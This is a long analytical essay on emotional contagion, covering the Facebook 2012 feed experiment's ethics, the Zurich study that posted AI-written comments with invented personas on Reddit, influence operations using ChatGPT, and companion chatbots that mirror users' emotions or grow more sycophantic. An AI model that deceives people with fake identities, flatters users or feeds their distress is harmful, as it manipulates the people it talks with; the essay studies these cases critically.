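Yarkoni thinks the experiment clearly met the first two conditions and had a good case on the others. His argument on the third is poor. He says that Facebook's internal policy probably ruled out asking for consent, but a company can change its own policy. He also says that asking would have made the experiment no longer random. But researchers could have assigned volunteers to groups at random, which would have kept the comparison fair, although the volunteers would not have been a random sample of users.

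The fourth condition would have been easy to meet. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* describes researcher Mary Gray's suggestion that Facebook could have emailed participants the results, with links to the happy and sad moments missing from their feeds. Hancock later favoured telling people after an experiment, because he thought asking beforehand was unrealistic given how common online experiments are. The paper gives no sign that Facebook told anyone.

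### The Expression of Concern

PNAS published an Editorial Expression of Concern about the paper in July 2014. In it, Inder Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote that obtaining consent and letting participants opt out are best practices in most instances under the Common Rule. PNAS requires its authors to follow the rule, but Facebook did not have to follow it when collecting the data, and the rule did not prevent the researchers from using the data. The editors had therefore thought it appropriate to publish. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's practices may have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and allowing people to opt out.

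In its Expression of Concern, PNAS did not question the data, the analysis or the conclusion that emotions had spread, and it did not retract the paper. Anyone who cites the notice as a reason to doubt the findings has misread it. The scientific objections to word counts and effect sizes have to be judged separately.

### Why critics objected

Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, argues that experimenting on users without consent or institutional oversight raises serious ethical and legal concerns. In 2014 Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, had written that informed consent requires researchers, at a minimum, to describe the study, disclose foreseeable risks, provide a contact for questions and let people leave without penalty. Accepting a general data policy, possibly years earlier, meets none of these requirements.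 He also pointed out that Facebook labels even the advertisements it shows but did not label the altered feeds.

This objection does not depend on what the experiment did to anyone's mood. Scientific American's *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?* argues that people can reasonably consider it a harm in itself to be made research subjects without their knowledge. Similarly, a doctor who secretly tests a pill on patients wrongs them even if the pill is harmless.

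Other critics said that Facebook had harmed people's moods. Katy Waldman wrote in Slate that the company had "intentionally made thousands upon thousands of people sad". The experiment cannot support that claim, because it measured words and found very small changes in them. But the researchers had encouraged this reading by writing that people had come to "experience the same emotions". Some Facebook users replied to Kramer's explanation of the study by describing their own depression and their worry that such experiments could make it worse. An average effect near zero does not rule out harm to a few people like them.

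On 3 July 2014, EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to act against Facebook for deceiving users, and said the company had "purposefully messed with people's minds". Data protection authorities in Ireland and Britain said they would look into the experiment. Grimmelmann argued that Maryland law made research on users illegal without a review board's approval. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* called this interpretation a stretch and said it could make very basic product tests illegal in many industries.

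### Why defenders thought the outrage misplaced

Yarkoni argued that every News Feed is manipulated, because Facebook chooses every item in it. Facebook and other large companies also constantly run experiments on their users, mostly to make money. The 2012 experiment only removed posts from feeds that were already full of news about births, deaths and break-ups, so he saw no risk in it beyond the ordinary risk of using Facebook.

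A group of ethicists led by the bioethicist Michelle Meyer took a similar view in Nature in July 2014, calling the experiment controversial but not an "egregious breach of either ethics or law". One of them, the philosopher Alex John London, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Facebook Study Did Not Breach Research Ethics* (2014) that explicit consent was unnecessary because users could reasonably expect Facebook to change the ranking for some of them. He still believed that the company should have sought an IRB's review and that obtaining consent would have been better.

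London's argument depends on what users expected, and many did not expect to be experimented on. Yarkoni had written that most people knew websites constantly experimented on them. Within days he admitted that he was "very clearly wrong", because so many of those complaining had had no idea. Research cited by Puschmann and Bozdag found that most Facebook users did not know exactly how the algorithm worked, or even that it filtered their feeds. Pointing out that companies run such tests all the time is a good reply to critics who single out the 2012 experiment, but not to those who object to all secret tests.

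Michelle Meyer (2015), writing with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, continued the argument in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*. An A/B test gives one version of something to some people and another version to others. The illusion is the belief that such a test is worse than imposing one of the versions on everyone untested. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes later studies in which Meyer and her colleagues gave people short stories about decision-makers. Many of those who read about a test objected that nobody had asked for consent. Fewer than 1% of those who read about an untested policy imposed on everyone mentioned consent, although in both cases people received one of the same two policies without being asked.

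The argument fits the half of the 2012 experiment that reduced negative posts better than the half that reduced positive ones. Kramer said that Facebook worried about friends' negativity driving people away, so the company might plausibly have reduced negative posts for everyone. It is harder to imagine Facebook introducing a feed with up to 90% of the positive posts removed. Without the test, the people who received that feed would probably have kept their usual one.

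Defenders also predicted that the backlash would lead companies to keep their research private. Yarkoni wrote that Facebook had no duty to publish anything, and that criticism would stop it from sharing results but not from running experiments. Keegan asked whether users would be any safer if engineers and marketers replaced the company's social scientists. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *All the world’s a laboratory?*, agreed that the danger was real but thought companies should address it by adopting academic standards.

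The prediction is difficult to check, because nobody outside the companies knows what they would otherwise have published. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that platforms still routinely run large experiments and typically do not disclose them. But Meta, Facebook's parent company, still published some research. It worked with academics on a series of experiments around the 2020 US election, including the deactivation study. Condom-Tibau and colleagues describe such partnerships as rare and highly selective.

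### Both negligible and harmful

Both sides had trouble keeping their claims about the size of the effect consistent. Kramer and colleagues wrote that even a tiny effect was "not negligible" at Facebook's scale. Once the criticism began, Kramer stressed that the impact on participants had been the minimum needed to detect it. If the total effect across all users matters in judging the importance of the research, it should also matter in judging harm. Critics could not consistently claim both that the experiment had failed to measure feelings and that it had proved Facebook made people sad, though mostly different critics made these two claims.

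A person can, however, think the effect was negligible and still object to the experiment. Consent aside, researchers have to judge risk before an experiment, and Facebook ran this one partly to find out how strongly friends' posts affect people. Hancock's earlier chat study had found a fairly large drop in mood among students who talked to a saddened partner. That was a very different situation, but it would have given a review board in 2011 some reason to ask about vulnerable users. The tiny result shows that the average outcome was mild, but not that it was safe to skip that question.

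Kramer apologised on Facebook on 29 June 2014. According to The Journal's *Author of controversial Facebook study says he's sorry for anxiety caused*, he spoke for all three researchers and regretted the anxiety and the way they had presented the study. He wrote that they had never meant to upset anyone, and that the benefits of the paper may not have justified "all of this anxiety". He did not apologise for running the experiment without asking people, but said that Facebook's internal review had improved since 2012.

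The experiment's effect on emotions was probably never the main issue for many people. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) analysed readers' comments on news articles about the experiment and found fundamental disagreements about what Facebook is and what its relationship with users should be. People who regard the News Feed as a company's product will expect the company to adjust it, while those who regard it as a way of hearing from friends will see the same adjustment as interference.

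### Experiments with volunteers

Researchers outside the platforms cannot repeat the 2012 experiment exactly, because only Facebook can alter the feeds of a random sample of its users. Their closest alternative is usually to recruit volunteers who install a browser extension, as in the X experiment.

Far fewer people take part in the later experiments with volunteers. The larger of the two X experiments had 727 participants, and a sample of that size can detect only a Cohen's d above about 0.15 (2 × 1.96 ÷ √727). The largest effect in the 2012 experiment was 0.02, which would take about 78,000 volunteers to detect reliably, more than a hundred times as many. A small experiment with volunteers that found no change in people's words would therefore not contradict the 2012 result. In-feed surveys partly make up for the smaller samples, since they measure feelings directly and the effects on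 X were much larger than in the 2012 experiment.

Volunteers also differ from other users. The X experiment left out people without a party or with little politics in their feeds, and it was unlikely to attract anyone who uses X only on a phone or doesn't want researchers to see their feed. Its results may not hold for those people. For example, if people with depression react more strongly and are less likely to volunteer, the experiment will underestimate the average effect.

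Researchers can ask for consent without revealing what the experiment changes, and most participants on X didn't notice any change. The technical limits are harder to overcome. A browser extension can hide, label or reorder the posts a platform delivers, but it can't change how the platform selects or distributes them, and an update to the website can break the extension.

Condom-Tibau and colleagues see an alternative in open platforms such as Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds and apps. Researchers can change how posts are ranked there without the company's permission, and users can knowingly choose an experimental feed. Researchers could therefore run an experiment on friends' emotional posts with consent, though only among people who chose to join.

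### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Some researchers have continued to experiment on people without telling them. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, announced that researchers from the University of Zurich had spent months posting AI-written comments there to test how persuasive they were. Some of the accounts had invented personal histories, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

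As in Facebook's 2012 experiment, the people in the study did not know about it and could not opt out. The deception went further, though, because the Zurich researchers posted false testimony from invented people, whereas Facebook had withheld real posts by people's friends. Facebook could also cite its own terms, but the Reddit comments broke the forum's rules, and the university researchers could not describe their work as a company's routine product test.

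Unlike the Facebook experiment, the Zurich project had gone before a university ethics committee, but users still learned of it only afterwards. Scientific American's article had warned in 2014 that a board's approval does not guarantee that researchers will treat people ethically. The Zurich experiment was also about changing opinions rather than emotions, so its results would have been poor evidence about contagion even if the researchers had published them.

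## Emotionally loaded posts written or edited by AI

AI wrote the comments in the Zurich experiment, and it now writes or edits many ordinary posts as well. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, cite an estimate that AI generates more than 40% of the long-form posts on LinkedIn, a network for professionals. If negative emotion passes to readers through posts, AI might spread it more cheaply than people can. To reach that conclusion from the studies of human posts, an argument needs four premises:

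1. Readers react to an emotional post in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.
2. AI makes negative posts more numerous, more intense or better targeted.
3. Those posts reach people.
4. Their effects last or add up.

All four conditions have to hold for the same posts. If AI made only unread posts angrier, and increased readership only for cheerful posts, nobody's mood would get worse.

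### Reactions to AI-written emotion

On the social appraisal account, readers take a furious post about a fare rise as a sign that someone has looked at the new fares and found them outrageous. If an AI produced the fury on request, it isn't a sign of that, so readers who know this have less reason to get angry themselves. Readers who don't know will presumably react as usual, and the fare rise itself may anger people whoever reports it. The first premise could therefore hold for undisclosed AI posts but not for labelled ones.

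Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested what happens to posts that AI systems pass to one another. (Ferrara also co-wrote the 2015 study of Twitter timelines.) They gave a post to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model, and continued for 100 rounds. Finally, the model rewrote the text for a human reader. About 200 people then read either the original or the final versions of two personal posts, one mildly emotional and one intensely so, and rated them from 1 to 7.

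| Rating | Mild post, original | Mild post, after AI | Intense post, original | Intense post, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 | 6.02 | 4.74 |
| I understand the author's feelings | 4.57 | 3.35 | 5.14 | 4.57 |
| I feel connected to the author | 3.22 | 2.55 | 4.01 | 3.38 |
| I want to offer support | 3.54 | 3.10 | 4.15 | 3.59 |
| I would share it | 2.20 | 2.80 | 2.54 | 2.53 |

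The drops in perceived genuineness were large (Cohen's d = 0.97 for the mild post and 0.87 for the intense one). Readers also felt less connected to the authors, but they were more willing to share the mild post after AI had relayed it, so a post can spread further even when it has lost emotional force.

These results count against the first premise, but the relays changed the posts themselves, so readers may have reacted to blander writing rather than to anything specific to AI. Posts relayed through 100 people would probably have lost much of their emotion too, but Ghafouri and Ferrara did not run that comparison. They also did not ask readers how they felt, and someone who doubts that a sad post is genuine may still feel sadder after reading it.

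When AI writes an emotional message from scratch, readers can prefer it to a human one. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared how three older language models and a group of people with a background in psychology answered 101 Reddit posts by people seeking support. Raters gave the human replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20. But good replies to such posts comfort people rather than pass on distress, so this experiment is little guide to how readers would react to an AI-written complaint.

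Researchers can separate the effect of the words from the effect of knowing who wrote them by varying the true author and the label independently, so that some people read AI text labelled as human and others read human text labelled as AI. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) applies this design to relationship advice. The researchers used their first experiment to revise their predictions for a second. They expected readers to see more understanding of other people's feelings, and more motivation to help, in AI-written advice than in human-written advice. They expected neither the author nor the label to affect how much emotional empathy (roughly, sharing another person's feeling) readers saw.

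Labels do change how people regard a text. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers explained why their opinion of a text had changed after they learned of AI's part in it. The researchers counted 71 responses about a loss of human touch and sincerity, and 82 about AI being wrong for the occasion, particularly where the social and emotional stakes were high. One reader of a letter of encouragement had wanted the sender to write "in their own voice". These comments explain why opinions changed, but not by how much. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged messages and their senders more harshly if they believed AI had helped. They also cite evidence that readers are bad at telling AI text from human text, so most undisclosed AI posts will not be judged more harshly.

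None of these experiments on text measured the reader's own emotion. A direct test would show four groups similar sad posts, varying both the actual author (a person or an AI) and the author given on the label, and then ask the readers how sad they felt. Until someone runs that test, the first premise is a reasonable guess for posts that don't disclose the AI's role, but it is doubtful for posts labelled as AI-written.

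### The tone of AI-written posts

Unless someone asks for strong emotion, AI often tones it down. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier research, reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but studies disagree on whether it is more positive or more negative. The difference also depends on the type of text. AI-written news articles contained less fear and anger than human-written ones, but AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than real reviews.

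Ghafouri and Ferrara traced how emotions changed as AI relayed them. They wrote five versions of a post about changing jobs, each expressing a different emotion, and sent each through 100 chains of AI relays. After 100 relays, an AI judge still classed 94% of the angry posts as angry and 96% of the anxious ones as anxious. Only 4% of the disgusted posts kept their disgust, and 61% became hopeful.

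The last step, in which the model rewrote the text for a human reader, changed the angry and anxious posts much more than the relays had. It cut the share of angry posts that were still angry from 94% to 59%, and the share of anxious posts that were still anxious from 96% to 27%. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful. This step is also the most like asking a chatbot to tidy up a message before posting it. However, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested only one model and did not ask it to preserve the tone, and a user could presumably get an angrier post by asking for one.

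If AI editing softens negative posts, the four-premise argument supports the opposite conclusion, that widespread use of AI would reduce whatever contagion there is.

Measurements from real platforms show small differences in tone. Wu and colleagues analysed 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026, using a detector that scores the extent of AI writing or editing from 0 to 1. They compared posts by the same author, which removes lasting differences between cheerful and gloomy people. For each 0.1 rise in the score, posts were 0.004 standard deviations less positive. If the relationship is linear, a post scored 1 would be only 0.04 standard deviations less positive than one scored 0.

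Even that slight fall may not reflect more negativity. The measure is the probability that a post is positive minus the probability that it is negative, so a shift from positive to neutral would also lower it. LinkedIn is also an unlikely place to find angry posts written by AI. The fifth of authors with the highest AI scores wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, compared with 5.9% for the fifth with the lowest scores.

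AI may increase the number of posts, but the evidence is mixed. Authors whose AI scores rose posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period than in the first. Authors whose scores fell also posted 4.5% more often, though they should have posted less if AI use alone drove the number of posts. Authors whose scores barely changed posted 5.7% less often.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that misleading posts were less negative when AI had generated them, even though people who spread misinformation often want to alarm others. Of the AI-generated posts, 12.37% were positive, a higher share than among other misleading posts. The share of negative posts was lower than the 72.25% found among misleading posts made without AI. The AI-generated posts were also less often about politics (38.78% against 46.94%), and the researchers suggest that many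 were meant to be funny or entertaining.

Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, tested AI writing tools by putting 680 people in the United States into online discussion groups of five. The groups talked for ten minutes each about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, while the others had a chat assistant, suggested replies, feedback on drafts or suggested conversation starters.

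All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, comments averaged 28.6 words, compared with 18.8 without AI. All four also led to more "dislike" reactions, and people in the groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters found the comments less informative and of lower quality. Møller and colleagues describe a "negative spill-over effect" on the rest of the conversation, meaning a decline in quality rather than a spread of negative emotion.

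The extra dislikes suggest that AI text can irritate readers even when it expresses no irritation. That could worsen a reader's mood, but it would not be contagion. If anything, the suggested replies encouraged agreement. Participants could choose replies that agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral, and they chose to agree with the other person 48.6% of the time and to disagree 21.4% of the time. On universal basic income, the most divisive topic, they chose to agree 51.3% of the time.

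None of these studies tested targeting, in which AI adapts an emotional post to the person who will read it. Møller's participants complained that the AI's text was generic and impersonal, which suggests the tools did little targeting in 2025. The invented personal histories in the Zurich researchers' comments might have made the comments more moving, but the researchers withheld their results. AI text written using information about a reader's fears could be far more effective than AI text is on average.

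### Agents on MoltBook

MoltBook is a network resembling Reddit where only AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their own, can post, while people can only watch. For *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected over a million posts and about three million comments by 148,000 agents from the site's first month, which began on 27 January 2026. They used the language model GPT-5.1-nano to label the emotions in posts and comments from MoltBook and Reddit.

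Anger was much more common among people on Reddit than among the agents, particularly in comments, while the agents expressed more joy and trust. Conflict, defined as open antagonism towards another participant, was about equally common in the two sites' posts but much rarer in the agents' comments than in people's.

Agents that mostly talk to each other therefore do not seem to drift towards anger, at least not within a month. But the comparison with Reddit is rough. Different topics could explain part of the gap, and 57.2% of all MoltBook posts were automated messages for a token-trading scheme. If the comparison includes those messages, it partly reflects the scheme rather than the agents' usual tone. Feng and colleagues also cite research showing that people, rather than agents, started many of the site's viral episodes.

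Feng and colleagues call the conflict contagious, despite its low level. When a post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments below it were hostile too, compared with 3.6% below other posts. After a hostile first comment, the figure rose from 11.1% to 25.9%. But a divisive topic could provoke both the hostile post and the hostile replies. The replies may also have attacked the poster, like the angry replies to ragebait, instead of joining the poster's attack. The labels describe only text, so at most they show that expressed hostility spread.

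Most hostile comments on MoltBook got no reply, and hostile replies to them were rare. Human users might respond very differently to an agent's hostile comment.

### Pictures edited to change emotion

AI can also alter the pictures in a feed. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) tried to make pictures less emotionally gripping, hoping that people would spend less time browsing. They trained a model on 20,460 images that people had rated for pleasantness and intensity. An image generator then redrew pictures in small steps, using the model's predictions at every step to make them neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and low in intensity. The generator added clothing, aged faces, changed expressions and sometimes removed people. It also altered some people's skin tone, which the researchers had not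 intended.

In a first experiment, 56 people rated 12 pictures, each in five versions. They rated the originals as slightly unpleasant on average, and the redrawn versions as close to neutral and less intense.

The effect did not appear when people browsed a feed. In a second experiment, 182 people browsed Instagram posts with original, grey or redrawn pictures, then rated their emotions. Those who saw redrawn pictures did not differ significantly from those who saw the originals in how pleasant or intense their emotions were, or in how long they stayed. The researchers had kept only pictures that the editing visibly changed, which should have made an effect easier to find.

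The second experiment was less sensitive than the first. In the first, each person rated every version of every picture, so the researchers could compare the same person's ratings across versions, whereas in the second, each person saw one kind of feed and rated the whole experience once. With about 60 people in each group, only a difference of roughly 0.35 standard deviations or more would have been significant, so the experiment may have missed a modest effect of the edits. Still, the strong reactions to single pictures poorly predicted how people felt after seeing dozens of them.

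Gebhardt and colleagues point out that the same technique could make pictures more arousing to keep people online, but they did not test this. Their results support part of the second premise, that AI editing can shift the emotion in a picture, but only in the calming direction.

### How far the posts reach

People who run influence operations, which secretly promote political views through fake identities, have a motive to produce emotional posts in bulk. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations that used ChatGPT. In one, Iranian operators generated batches of comments in English and Persian on political topics. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the comments attracted relatively few likes, views or replies.

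Most earlier operations did no better. OpenAI found that typical tweets by the Iranian operation STORM-2035 had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. Another operation flooded Facebook and TikTok with comments, but most of those OpenAI found had no replies, likes or shares, and none had ten or more.

One possible exception is an operation called Sneer Review. Two of its TikTok videos gained 25,000 likes between them, and tweets from its main account typically had around 10,000 views. But the operators had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments on these posts, so OpenAI warns that the likes and views may be partly fake too.

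These reports probably underestimate how far AI-written propaganda can reach. OpenAI can describe only the operations it detects among its own users, and the most successful ones may have gone unnoticed. Likes and replies also measure exposure poorly. Contagion requires only that someone reads a post, and an angry comment under a popular video may have thousands of readers who never respond.

The Iranian operators reached more people by using seven fake journalist identities to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. They used ChatGPT to help improve the articles and write the pitches to editors. In the other operation, Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked papers and write scripts for audio clips. Some of these falsehoods spread widely enough that officials denied them. Antoniuk describes the reach of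 this material but not its emotional tone or its effect on readers.

Automated accounts can also spread emotion by retweeting what people write. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*, studied about 195,000 tweets about COVID-19 from early 2020, before the current chatbots existed. Software identified about 9% of the tweets as coming from bots. In most cases, bots retweeted more negative emotion from people than people did from bots. The main exception was anger about COVID-19 in the United States, where people retweeted more anger from bots than bots did from people. Bots' sadness about health risks hardly spread to human accounts.

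Shi and colleagues call this emotion transmission, but they measured it by multiplying retweets by LIWC scores, so it is evidence of sharing rather than contagion. It suggests that the bots of 2020 mattered more for spreading angry posts by humans than for writing their own. Better AI writing would add little to a bot's ability to spread other people's posts.

Ordinary users don't have to build an audience from nothing, and their AI-assisted posts on LinkedIn reach people. Wu and colleagues found that posts got 1.5% more reactions and comments for each 0.1 increase in AI score, or about 16% more over the whole range (1.015¹⁰). Most of the difference came from AI-assisted posts being longer and containing fewer links. After the researchers adjusted for length, links and eight other features, the AI score had no clear relationship with total engagement. AI-assisted posts were also less positive,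 which slightly reduced their engagement because more positive posts got more reactions and comments.

The second and third premises are therefore plausible, but for different posts. The AI-assisted posts known to reach people are about as positive as other posts, while politically motivated AI-written comments have mostly gone unnoticed. Both premises could hold for the same posts if popular accounts started using AI to write ragebait and engagement-based ranking promoted it. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

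### How long the effects might last

The experiments with AI are too short to show whether any emotional effect lasts. Møller's participants talked for half an hour, and Gebhardt's browsed for five minutes. Wu and colleagues tracked authors for a median of 123 days when they studied changes in AI use, but they recorded posts and the responses to them, not how readers felt.

The 2014 experiment and the study on X, where the anger was probably short-lived, do not show whether months of a slightly gloomier feed would wear people down or whether they would get used to it.

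AI makes the effects of emotional posts even harder to predict, because readers may react differently as they learn more about AI. Emotional posts that sound like a chatbot might affect them less over time. Readers could also become suspicious of posts written by people. In Møller's experiment, people in the groups with AI tools suspected around 40% of the other participants of using AI, compared with 14% in the groups without. If readers doubt that a friend's sad post is genuine, they may feel less sadness and sympathy, even if the friend wrote it without AI.

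### A worked example

Suppose AI-written posts make up 20% of a feed and replace other posts at random. Half of the AI posts are negative, compared with 22.4% of the rest, which is the share that Facebook's software found in 2012. The negative share of the feed is then

(0.8 × 22.4%) + (0.2 × 50%) = 27.9%

which is a rise of 5.5 percentage points. In the 2014 experiment, at a typical omission rate of about 60%, people's use of negative words changed by about 0.06 points for every 10-point change in the negative share of their feeds. By that estimate, a rise of 5.5 points would lead people to write about three more negative words in every 10,000. Someone who writes 200 words a week would add one negative word every 15 weeks. The effect would be about 0.01 standard deviations, half the size of the largest effect in the experiment.

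The next table repeats the calculation with different assumptions about the AI posts, which still make up 20% of the feed.

| Share of AI posts that are negative | Negative share of feed | Change in feed (points) | Change in negative words per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20.9% | −1.5 | 1 fewer |
| 22.4% | 22.4% | 0 | None |
| 50% | 27.9% | +5.5 | 3 more |
| 100% | 37.9% | +15.5 | 9 more |

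The effect of AI posts on a feed's tone depends on how they differ from the posts they replace. Even a large number of AI posts would leave the tone unchanged if they were as negative as everyone else's, and would improve it if they were milder.

The estimate depends on several assumptions, any of which could be wrong:

- Adding negative posts has the opposite effect to removing them, and the effect grows in proportion. The 2014 experiment did not test this.
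- Readers react to AI posts as Facebook users reacted to posts by their friends. If they care less about strangers, or suspect that AI wrote the post, the effect will be smaller.
- The AI posts are as mild as the posts that Facebook's software classed as negative in 2012. Hostile political posts on X had a much larger immediate effect on readers, and AI-written hostility might too.
- A change in people's words reflects a change of similar size in their feelings. Word counts track individual moods so poorly that the true change in feeling could be several times larger, or zero.
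- The AI share of the feed stays at 20%. A ranking algorithm that favours angry posts could raise it, and one that filters out AI posts could reduce it to almost nothing.
- The average is a fair description of most readers. A person with depression, or one whose fears an AI has learned to exploit, might react far more strongly than this calculation allows.

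## Chatbots that mirror a user's emotions

Unlike AI-written posts, which reach many readers at once, a chatbot's replies go to one person and depend on what that person has just said, so emotion could pass both ways. A gloomy message could produce a gloomy reply, which could make the user gloomier still.

In the 2014 Facebook experiment, Kramer and colleagues deliberately altered only the News Feed, not direct messages, so the tiny effect they found doesn't show how emotion spreads in a conversation. Hancock's earlier chat experiment is a closer comparison and found a much larger effect, although both partners were people.

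### How companion chatbots match users

Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI act as a friend or partner. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied screenshots of more than 30,000 conversations with these chatbots, which users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The screenshots contained 216,345 messages, or about five per conversation.

The researchers treated consecutive messages by the same speaker as one turn. A classifier trained on Reddit comments then scored each turn from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions. For all eight, the more of an emotion the user expressed, the more of it appeared in the chatbot's reply. When a user's joy score was 0.1 higher, the joy score of the reply was about 0.033 higher. The equivalent figures were 0.017 for sadness and 0.011 for anger.

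These figures show that the chatbots only partly matched users' emotions, although Chu and colleagues conclude that they amplified them. Classifier errors probably make the figures too low, but amplification would require the emotion in a reply to change by more than 0.1 when the user's changed by 0.1. Replies to the first turn in which a user strongly expressed an emotion contained more of that emotion than the chatbots usually expressed. This shows that the chatbots responded to the user's emotion, but not that they amplified it. On average, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than users did, and more joy and optimism, but also more sadness.

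Matching scores do not always mean a shared emotion. In one of the paper's examples, a user swears at a chatbot, which replies by screaming in rage. Both messages express anger, but the chatbot's is directed at the user, much like the anger in replies to ragebait.

The study shows chatbots matching users' emotions rather than users catching emotions from chatbots. Chu and colleagues found that the user was more often the first to strongly express seven of the eight emotions. They suggest that longer conversations might show more influence of chatbots on users. People also tend to post their most striking conversations, so ordinary ones may look different.

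*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that language models became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user, when they had information about the user's recent mood. The researchers supplied this information either in background instructions, as a chatbot's memory feature might, or as an earlier message from the user. A low mood that a user mentions once could therefore still influence a chatbot's replies days later.

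A chatbot's earlier replies can also make its later ones more negative. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), researchers gave a language model impossible puzzles and repeatedly told it its answers were wrong. By the fifth turn, about 80% of its replies scored at least 5 on a frustration scale. When the researchers removed its earlier replies from the conversation, the figure was about 14%. Frustration did not build up when they replaced the criticism with neutral prompts such as "Continue".

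### Praising and blaming ChatGPT

In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) tested what happens when users adopt an emotional tone with a chatbot. In July 2025 they recruited 200 US employees with supervisory duties and randomly assigned them to write to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with praise, anger, blame or no emotion. Praise meant telling it to be proud of its answer, and blame meant telling it to be ashamed.

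Participants first asked the chatbot to write a public statement for a company whose toy had led to health complaints. They then sent two more messages asking for improvements, using their assigned tone. Four raters scored how much the statement improved on a scale of 1 to 5. The table gives the results for the 131 people left after exclusions, with Cohen's d calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

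| Tone | Average improvement | d against neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 | |
| Praise | 3.70 | 0.68 |
| Anger | 3.53 | 0.53 |
| Blame | 3.32 | 0.34, not significant |

The differences are less certain than the published P values suggest (0.007 for praise and 0.036 for anger). Those tests appear to count 268 ratings as independent, although most people contributed two. The raters were not told the assigned tones, but they could probably guess them because they also checked whether participants had expressed the right emotion. This part of the study does not show mirroring, because the raters judged the quality of the statements, and a statement in response to anger can be better without being angrier.

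In a second task, participants asked whether the company should warn customers if doing so might destroy it and cost 200 jobs. The results are unreliable. The overall differences between tones narrowly missed statistical significance, and the paper's abstract and results section give different accounts of what anger and blame changed. One reported average of 1.08 and its standard deviation of 0.99 cannot both be correct on the 1-to-5 scale the paper describes.

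Bernays and colleagues then tested whether the tone carried over to other people. Participants had up to five minutes to answer an email from an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten a testing step before a product launch. They were supposed to write without AI. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid a white-text instruction to use the word "oblivious" and discarded the 19 replies that contained it.

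Two raters scored the 151 remaining emails from 1 to 5. People who had blamed ChatGPT expressed more negative emotion than people who had praised it (2.21 against 1.38, d = 0.70). Their emails were also more hostile (2.08 against 1.21, d = 0.82) and more disappointed (2.78 against 1.61, d = 0.79).

These differences are large, but the researchers report none between either group and the neutral one. Blaming ChatGPT may therefore have made people harsher, or praising it may have made them kinder. Either could have happened without people catching an emotion from ChatGPT, because they had just practised blame or praise on instruction and may have carried on in the same style. Bernays and colleagues did not measure the participants' mood.

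### Mood before and after a conversation

Experiments that measure mood mostly find that chatbots improve it briefly. Wang (2026), in *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation*, asked 380 adults in China to describe a recent upsetting event. Their negative emotion rose to 4.85 on a seven-point scale, then fell to about 3.2 after three exchanges with a chatbot. Half used a version that helped them reinterpret the event and choose a way to cope, and half used one that reassured them and invited them to come back for comfort. Both versions gave the same relief.

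Every participant talked to a chatbot, so some of the relief may have come from the passage of time or from writing about the event. In a later task, participants read about another setback and wrote, without using AI, how they would handle it. Their negative emotion fell by 0.99 points in the coping group and 0.71 in the reassurance group, which suggests that time or writing may also explain some of the earlier relief. The reassurance group also intended more strongly to rely on AI in future (3.68 against 3.05 out of 7).

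The benefit is harder to find over longer periods. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,028 UK adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated their mood before and after each conversation. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and intimate.

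Warm chatbots left people's mood about 2.5 points out of 100 better than cold ones did, but the difference shrank over the weeks. By the end of the study, the two groups' emotional health did not differ (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

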